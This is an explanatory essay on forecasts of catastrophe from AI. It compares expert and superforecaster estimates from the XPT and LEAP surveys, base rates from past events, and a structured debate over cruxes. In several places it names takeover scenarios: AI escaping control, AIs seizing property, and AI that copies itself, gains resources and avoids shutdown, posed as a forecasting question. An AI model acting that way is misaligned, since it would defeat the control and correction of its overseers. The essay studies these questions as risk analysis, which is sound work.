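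The gap between the two groups more than halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from 12 to 8. Both groups lowered their estimates, but the experts lowered theirs by more.

Karger is cautious about attributing the change to persuasion. The change was statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but they were not, because participants had spent months reading one another's arguments. News during those months may also have reassured the experts by showing that more people were working on AI safety. The XPT had no comparison group of experts who kept forecasting without the debate, so there is no way to separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of news. The groups' forecasts of extinction from AI by 2050 and of extinction from all causes also moved somewhat closer together. Karger had hoped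 for more, and he told Rodriguez that persuasion was "largely a wash".

### A second panel, with different experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, makes it possible to check whether the groups' forecasts have changed since. LEAP surveys its members about once a month and does not put them into teams to argue. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

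LEAP's organisers chose the experts mainly because policymakers would be likely to consult them, whereas the XPT admitted qualified people who were willing to spend months on existential risk. LEAP also requires less effort. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

LEAP members give a range as well as a best guess on many questions. Murphy and colleagues used these responses to find that about 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from individuals being unsure of their own answers, and 51% came from experts disagreeing with each other.

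In those first surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about AI progress, and where they disagreed, experts usually expected more of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same pattern in the fourth survey. That August, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described separate research that found a wider gap. Experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI systems doing AI research would triple the growth rate of effective computing power by 2029.

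### Superforecasters raise their expectations

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP again asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, a question from its first survey. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels of the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

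The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the difference between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. In 2025, 38% of superforecasters chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, more than chose any other. By 2026, their most common choice was "technology of the century", with 43%. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

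About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The averages rose partly because large increases were slightly more common than large decreases.

In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts. Superforecasters have come to largely agree with experts about how much AI will matter, but are still more optimistic that it will do good. A person could greatly raise their estimate of AI's impact without changing their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

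### What LEAP members said about harm

Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined by the same death toll as in the XPT. Experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

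| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 in the short run and by five over the longer periods. The multiplier may be smaller for later dates because the scenarios stop at 2030. If progress is slow until then, it could still speed up in the 2030s, and the 2% forecast for 2100 has to include that possibility.

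Experts expected rapid progress to affect other harms too, though usually less. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion in the slow world and $70 billion in the rapid one, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. They also gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would leave at least four of the ten largest economies under authoritarian government by 2040, up from two now. In the rapid world, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow world.

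On smaller disasters, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected it to involve AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

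This result rules out the idea that superforecasters doubt AI can do serious harm. It is much weaker evidence of their views on catastrophe. Killing a tenth of humanity means about 800 million deaths, roughly 16 million times the threshold of 50. Someone can expect a deadly power-grid failure by 2050 and still think it extremely unlikely that AI will kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Combining the slow and rapid forecasts

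A policymaker who wants one number has to combine the 2% and the 10%. This requires a probability that progress will be rapid, and the most obvious source is LEAP's own first report. Murphy and colleagues, writing in November 2025 about surveys that began that June, said the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Treating every other outcome as slow gives:

0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% = 2.3% + 1.5% = 3.8%

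This estimate is probably too low even if the inputs are right, because the original question also offered a moderate scenario. The average expert gave 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk in the moderate scenario is 6%, halfway between the other two, the total risk is 5.8%. If it is the same as in the rapid scenario, the total is 7.8%.

Strictly, though, nobody can combine medians in this way. The formula is valid for one person's probabilities. For a group, the answer depends on whether the people who expect rapid progress are also the ones who find it dangerous, and separate medians don't contain that information. Take three imaginary experts whose median risks are 2% and 10%, as in LEAP, and whose average chance of rapid progress is 23%:

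| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid, case A | Overall risk, case A | Chance of rapid, case B | Overall risk, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Ben | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 54% | 6.3% |
| Cara | 10% | 50% | 54% | 31.6% | 5% | 12% |

The two cases differ only in who expects rapid progress. The median overall risk is 2.8% in case A and 6.3% in case B, but the formula gives 3.8% for both. Using means throughout would not solve the problem, because it would still ignore any link between how likely people think rapid progress is and how dangerous they think it would be.

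The remedy is to calculate each person's overall risk and then take the median. The institute did something similar for AI's share of total risk, calculating each respondent's ratio before taking the median. It would have to ask the same people for a current probability of rapid progress, because the 23% dates from 2025 and experts have since raised their expectations of AI's impact. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of rapid progress would add 0.8 percentage points to the total risk.

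### What the 23% measured

The 23% has another problem. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous years, not how likely rapid progress was. The report then presented the average answer as a probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, then described it.

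A predicted share and a probability can be very different. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will say "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will say so even if it isn't. If this expert answers 23%, the underlying probability of rapid progress is only about 4%:

0.043 × 90% + 0.957 × 20% = 23%

With that probability, the combined risk of catastrophe falls from 3.8% to 2.3%. But 3.8% could also be too low. If the expert expects those shares to be 60% and 5%, an answer of 23% implies a 33% chance of rapid progress, and the combined risk rises to 4.6%.

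Respondents may not have answered the question as written. Its wording and scenario descriptions took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. titotal thinks many people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, in which case the original interpretation would be roughly right by accident.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended asking about the panel because the institute can check in 2030 what panellists say, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also pointed out that the report's main findings didn't depend on this question. titotal accepts that, but suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that the institute can score. That would have been better,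 since most readers wanted to know the direct probability.

Bouchard also objected that even in the slow scenario, some homes in 2030 have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which Bouchard considers very unlikely. Panellists who agreed had no slower scenario to choose, so the 2% risk "if progress is slow" would apply to a world with more capable AI than they expect.

### Has the 2022 gap narrowed?

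The rough totals from LEAP, between 2.3% and 7.8%, are all below the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT. Even the experts' 10% for a world of rapid progress is below it. The 3.8% estimate is closer to the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022 than to the experts' 12%.

The choice of experts could account for the whole difference between the LEAP and XPT estimates. LEAP's members are mostly prominent scientists, economists and company staff, while the XPT's AI experts were about 30 volunteers for a long tournament on existential risk. Nobody has shown that any of those 30 people lowered their estimates after 2022, so the difference does not establish that AI experts have become less worried.

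Superforecasters may have changed their minds too. The institute's account of Wave 9 gives catastrophe medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether the two groups are closer on catastrophe than they were in 2022. If superforecasters still said 2.13%, the experts' 3.8% would be less than twice as high, compared with 5.6 times in the XPT. But superforecasters have raised their estimate of AI's impact considerably since 2025, so some of them have probably raised their estimate of catastrophe as well.

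## Which past events resemble an AI catastrophe

Human extinction caused by AI resembles many kinds of past event to some degree, and the rates of those events range from almost zero to more than half. This makes it hard to tell from history whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is the better starting point for a forecast.

### One event, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. If 20% of smokers her age die within ten years and 3% of marathon runners do, the insurer has two accurate figures but still doesn't know which to use. Records of people who both smoke and run marathons would be better, but there are few such people, and fewer still who share her job and family history. If the insurer keeps adding traits, the group eventually contains only the woman herself, whose outcome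 isn't known yet.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem and usually see it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. But Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that other interpretations have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If he is right, asking a crowd doesn't avoid the problem, because a superforecaster who answers 0.38% has also decided, perhaps without noticing, which past events to treat as similar.

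*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that choosing a reference class becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can check its forecasts against outcomes for smokers, runners and many other groups. Human extinction caused by AI would be a single event, so nobody could check a forecast of it that way.

### Six kinds of past event

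In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected base rates from six kinds of past event. He calls the work rough and says it needed many subjective decisions. From each kind of event, he estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. The table gives his weighted averages for the first 50 years after such AI exists.

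| Reference class | Chance of extinction | AI's share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0.005% | No estimate |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | No estimate |
| States and companies | No estimate | 20% |

The averages for extinction differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and each one conceals further choices.

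### The arrival of a more capable species

About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If AI is to people as people were to mammoths, the base rate is 50%. But as far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other intelligent species has caused widespread extinctions, so he also calculates lower rates based on broader definitions of an intelligent species. Counting the eight great ape species, including humans, he divides the 50% by eight and gets 6.25%. Counting all 450 primate species, he gets 0.11%.

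He adds invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to a place without necessarily being clever. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced herbivores had no effect.

The megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years, so the 50-year figure also depends on how fast AI would act. Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to two assumptions. One is that AI would act as slowly as a biological species, which makes the risk from this comparison roughly zero over 50 years. The other is that AI could do as much computation in 50 years as all the humans who had lived by the time of the extinctions, and could do as much damage.

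Much of the popular argument about AI risk relies on this class. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reply that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Carlsmith's point favours counting the other apes. On the opposite view, humans crossed some threshold of general intelligence that chimpanzees did not, so only the human record matters and the rate is far higher.

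People also design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like. That is a reason to expect lower risk, though it assumes the designers know how to get what they want. Freitas-Groff gives this class more weight than any other and leans slightly toward thinking its rate is too low.

### Known threats, AI incidents and product recalls

The lowest rates come from dangers that scientists have studied, such as asteroids, exploding stars and bioterrorism. Bioterrorism has the highest rate in this group. Extending the pattern of death tolls from past attacks to eight billion deaths gives a chance of about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.056% over 50 years.

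Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably understates the risk from AI, because killing every last person by accident is very hard. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system pursuing a goal might look for survivors. However, researchers have good physical evidence that a large enough asteroid could cause extinction, and much less evidence that AI could.

Past AI incidents seem the most natural place to look, but in a public database going back to 1982, Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen in which AI systems killed people. He fitted several statistical curves to the death tolls and used them to estimate the chance of eight billion deaths. A normal curve gave zero, while a Pareto curve, which allows for rare and enormous events, gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of how well it fitted the data, so the answer depended on which one he assumed. His summary gives the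 50-year maximum as 0.1%, but that is the ten-year figure, and the same yearly rate over 50 years would give about 0.5%.

Product recalls provide plenty of data but no obvious definition of a catastrophe. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of US car models within 50 years, but only 8.2% for a defect that could kill someone. Safety problems take 1.35% of new drugs off the market. Recalls also become more common when regulators get stricter, so this measure makes a more careful society look more dangerous.

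### How many past inventions looked dangerous?

Superhuman AI would be an invention, and people have feared earlier inventions without going extinct. To turn that record into a probability, Freitas-Groff begins with what statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. This is a starting belief about the unknown chance that a threatening invention causes extinction. It favours values near 0 and 1 over those in the middle, and its average is 50%. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the average becomes:

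chance for the next invention = 0.5/(*n* + 1)

| Threatening inventions so far | Estimated chance that the next one causes extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 80 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

The estimate then depends on *n*, the number of past inventions counted. Freitas-Groff picked from a list of historic inventions those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction, though someone in 1900 might have made a quite different list. He had about ten when he grouped similar inventions together, which gives 4.5%, and 80 to 90 when he counted them separately, depending on the time horizon, which gives 0.6%. That difference is about as large as the one between the XPT's experts and superforecasters, and it comes from choices such as whether to count the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as one invention or two.

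The starting belief matters too. Suppose the initial chance is 1 in 300, Davidson's central value for a different question, and it falls with each safe invention as in his model with one virtual success. The estimate is then 1/310, or 0.32%, after ten safe inventions and 1/380, or 0.26%, after 80. Because the starting chance is so low, the number of inventions counted makes little difference.

Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results from this class as upper limits, because they start from 50% and ignore everything else people know. The record itself rules out only very high rates. If ten inventions had each had a 37% chance of ending humanity, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving all ten.

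### Extinction and control

States and companies combine many minds and can do things that no individual can, so some people regard them as existing superhuman intelligences. US government spending equals about 44% of the country's economic output, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. After adjusting for how quickly AI might gain a similar position, Freitas-Groff arrives at 20%. One weakness of this comparison is that states and companies consist of people. Pensioners still receive the money that a government spends on pensions, but citizens might not benefit in the same way from resources that AI controlled.

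His estimates of AI's share in the first 50 years range from 5% to 60% across all the classes that bear on control, with averages of 16% to 26%. These figures could include outcomes other than a violent takeover, such as AI running half the economy on its owners' instructions or AI leaving people better off. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between these figures and his lower ones for extinction.

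His range for extinction by 2070 is from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean is about 4%, while the geometric mean of the same data is about 0.03%, more than 100 times lower. The 50 years begin when superhuman AI arrives, so "by 2070" is correct only if it arrived at about the time he was writing. Anyone who thinks it may arrive later, or never, has to lower the estimate for 2070.

### What humanity's survival shows

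Some people would start much lower because *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If each of those years counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 0.037% chance of extinction from any cause in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, about a tenth of the superforecasters' figure for AI alone.

For nearly all of that time, though, people had no technology that could kill everyone. If the count begins in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons, there are only 82 trials, and the same rule gives a 47% chance of extinction by 2100. Hardly anyone believes that number, which mostly reflects the high risk the rule assumes before counting any trials. The long record is strong evidence that natural risks are low, but it is almost no evidence about the risks of new technology.

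The historical record also includes only catastrophes that someone survived. It can include an earthquake that destroyed a city, but not an invention that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on observed frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

Imagine 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 risky ones, where the inhabitants of each planet make ten dangerous inventions. On the safe planets, each invention has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and about 904 planets survive. On the risky planets the chance is 50%, and about one survives. Historians on every surviving planet find ten dangerous inventions and no extinctions, so the formula above gives them all a risk of 4.5% per invention. On the one risky planet that survived, this is far below the actual risk of 50%.

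A good reply is that survival is evidence of low risk. Of the roughly 905 planets that still have historians, 904 are safe, so a historian who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should bet that it is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument still works when there is only one planet and we don't know which kind it is. Until they settle that, it seems unwise to rely heavily on humanity's record of surviving dangerous inventions.

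This selection effect is weaker for some evidence. People can count craters on the Moon, where impacts kill no observers, and study disasters that killed many people but not everyone. Freitas-Groff points out that human-made dangers are mostly too recent for it to have distorted their record much.

The species comparison may have the opposite bias. Only a species that came to dominate its planet could compile statistics on extinction, so anyone who consults them will find that their own ancestors displaced other species. This is a reason to include in the comparison the ape species that did not displace others.

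### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since at least 2005 about whether past events can guide forecasts about AI. In a mailing-list exchange that year, Yudkowsky wrote that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, proposed a reference class of events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing else was like them, and suggested checking how often such events happened.

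Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess what this reference class would show before he chose it. He asked why Hanson didn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson agreed that choosing data based on which way they push the answer causes bias. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement."

Hanson's own outside view, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), was that another jump in the rate of growth might be overdue. He listed four past jumps, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The human population doubled about every 230,000 years before farming and about every 860 years after it, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. Hanson concluded that another jump could cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

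He also concluded that no single AI project would take over the world, because the pioneers of each jump had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than in the jump before. Britain started the industrial revolution, but the rest of Western Europe soon shared in it. One commenter replied that farms and factories were easy to copy, whereas AI developers can keep their code on their own servers.

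A forum user called taw put the expected AI transformation in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which taw said had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky answered in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He could have grouped the transformation with the origin of life and the first human designs, where anyone who expected things to continue as before would have been badly wrong. He called such an exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis" and declined to take part.

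His main argument is that the evidence for the outside view covers only cases where the new one differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Homework assignments meet that standard. Students who plan to finish ten days early typically finish one day early, and asking when they finished last time gives a better forecast. The shift from farming to self-improving AI doesn't meet it, and neither does any of Freitas-Groff's six classes.

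Yudkowsky is right that the outside view's success with homework and construction budgets is little evidence that it works for growth rates across two million years. But he offered only "weak, vague predictions" from reasoning about causes, and nobody has shown that this method works better for unprecedented events. In the comments, Hanson replied that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He wrote that the important question is how well tested the forecaster's concepts are, and he thought Yudkowsky's ideas about intelligence and self-improvement were poorly grounded.

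By 2023 Hanson had moved to more familiar comparisons. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, his essay for Quillette that year, argues that most innovation has been incremental and that the worst failures of AI control would probably look like military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners. He put the chance of one AI suddenly growing powerful enough to escape control at "much less than one percent". He based this on three features of the scenario that he considers rare in past technologies: sudden large advances, broad improvements in ability, and long secrecy within one project. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. They may not be independent, since a project that made a sudden broad advance would have strong reasons to keep it secret. His estimate also leaves out other routes to disaster that he accepts are possible, such as a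 coalition including many AIs seizing most property and leaving most people dead.

The term "outside view" adds to the confusion. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now apply it to many unrelated methods. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people also use it for deferring to the opinions of many others, correcting for suspected bias and averaging several models. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method. When an expert survey and a historical frequency are both called "the outside view", the evidence from cost overruns seems to support whichever one the speaker prefers.

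### Is any class close enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, think none of these classes can supply a usable number. They accept that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. An insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might change by a tolerable 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. Political crises are harder to classify, and extinction from AI is much less like anything that has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents because none helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

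They contrast this with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. They can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable law connecting small accidents to large ones, which is why Freitas-Groff's curves gave such different answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor are clearly right by the insurer's standard, since the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range differ by a factor of about 1,700. Their dismissal of the individual classes is less convincing. Freitas-Groff assumes that superhuman AI exists and asks what happens next, so the extinction of mammoths doesn't need to be evidence about whether anyone will build it. Whether less capable creatures usually keep control of their surroundings seems relevant to losing control of AI, even if it isn't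 enough to determine the probability.

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff answers the charge of reference class tennis by saying that some classes are more plausible than others, and that collecting them at least shows which ones a high or low forecast needs. His figures make this easy to calculate. Take just his two most heavily weighted classes, species at 6.69% and known extinction threats at 0.0054%, and let *w* be the weight on species:

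chance of extinction = *w* × 6.69% + (1 − *w*) × 0.0054%

Assuming AGI by 2070, the median XPT superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. The superforecasters' answer corresponds to a weight of 15% on the species comparison, and the experts' to 90%. The time horizons don't match exactly, and few participants can have reasoned this way. Still, the calculation lets people argue about whether advanced AI is more like a new species or an asteroid, instead of about a small probability.

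It also shows how hard it is to justify a very low number. Anyone who gives the species class even a 10% weight gets an estimate of at least 0.67%, however safe the other classes look. This holds for an arithmetic mean, which is the right average to use if one class is a good guide and nobody knows which. On that view, Freitas-Groff's 4% is easier to defend than his 0.03% as a starting point for a world that already has superhuman AI. The 4% could still be several times too high, because it includes the inventions class, which he regards as an upper limit, and because no data determine the weights.

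## Why months of debate did not close the gap

Superforecasters and AI experts stayed far apart in the XPT. Readers of the results soon suggested that the two groups might have argued too little, or that the experts might have included nobody who could make the case for concern well. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and much closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Risk Analysis.

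The method was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

### Who took part

In the XPT, the 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted 11 people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

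The researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap between these groups doesn't measure how far typical superforecasters and experts differ. The sceptics had already spent months in the XPT and kept their forecasts below 1%, so the selection favoured people whom the usual arguments don't persuade. The concerned participants were recommended as clear advocates for their view, and good advocates may be hard to persuade.

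### What changed in eight weeks

The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk. Both groups then debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's risk estimate. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

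The participants were forecasting existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
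| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, every sceptic still gave a lower estimate of the risk than every member of the concerned group. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't move in any clear direction.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate explains little of the change. Three of the six said they were reassured by how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason.

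Scholars are often reluctant to change their minds too. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had each other's arguments and few new facts about what AI will do later this century.

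### Did they misunderstand each other?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked every participant for the best three arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, the concerned participants gave the same arguments as the sceptics: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could also explain why the other side thought AI would be hard to control and why competition might make developers careless.

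The match between the lists is fairly good evidence against simple misunderstanding, though the researchers judged that match themselves. Someone can also repeat an argument correctly without appreciating how strong it is. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

Lack of effort is an even weaker explanation. It may have mattered in the XPT, where participant Damien Laird noticed comments and messages tailing off during the tournament. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped. But in 2023 the researchers paid people by the hour, moderated the calls and kept everyone on one subject, and the gap still barely narrowed.

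### How to measure a crux

Perhaps the groups disagreed because they expected different things from AI over the next few years. If so, finding out what happened by 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened.

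The rest is arithmetic. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%, gives some event a 20% chance, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened. Her estimate if it doesn't happen has to be:

(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%)/0.8 = 29.7%

The researchers then measured the "value of information", which is how much she expects the answer to improve her logarithmic score. A forecaster who believes a probability *p* expects a score of:

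*p* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*)

At a forecast of 25%, her expected log score is −0.562. Learning the answer to the crux would move her forecast to either 6.2%, where the expected score is −0.232, or 29.7%, where it is −0.608. She therefore expects an average of 0.2 × (−0.232) + 0.8 × (−0.608) = −0.533 once she knows the answer, which makes the crux worth 0.029. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would raise her score to zero, a gain of 0.562, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle.

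At least half of the concerned group had a question on the list that was at least 5% as informative to them as an oracle, and at least half of the sceptics had one that was nearly 10% as informative or more. But the best question differed from person to person, and no single question resolving by 2030 was more than about 2.4% as informative as an oracle to the median member of either group.

The measure gives little weight to events that a forecaster thinks will almost certainly not happen. The median sceptic would have raised her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. She put the chance of this happening at 0.25%, so she expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

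### What would change each group's mind

The table gives medians for five of the events. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. METR is the evaluation group then called ARC Evals.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
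| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

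People in each group would change their views most if others on their own side changed theirs. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said they would not change their views at all if those researchers became less worried. One of the seven, whom the report calls Gus, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate on learning whether the US economy had averaged 4% growth from 2023 to 2030, or whether the government required AI testing before release.

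### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

The question about METR narrowed the gap between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.

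Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than before. The researchers' own measure of disagreement, which uses logarithmic scores, puts the reduction at 5.35%.

Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming a little less worried if years pass and nobody finds these abilities, not from both sides moving equally.

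The 5% figure is less damning than it sounds. A consistent forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average to her present estimate. If Blake and Yael had agreed on the chance of the METR finding, the expected gap would have stayed at exactly 22.7 percentage points. All of the one-point reduction comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. A question can close most of a gap only if most of it came from disagreement about that question.

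The report gives an imaginary example. Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether such growth occurred would remove 99% of their disagreement. Nobody found a question that would do this for the real participants, which is good evidence that their disagreement does not come from the pre-2030 events they considered.

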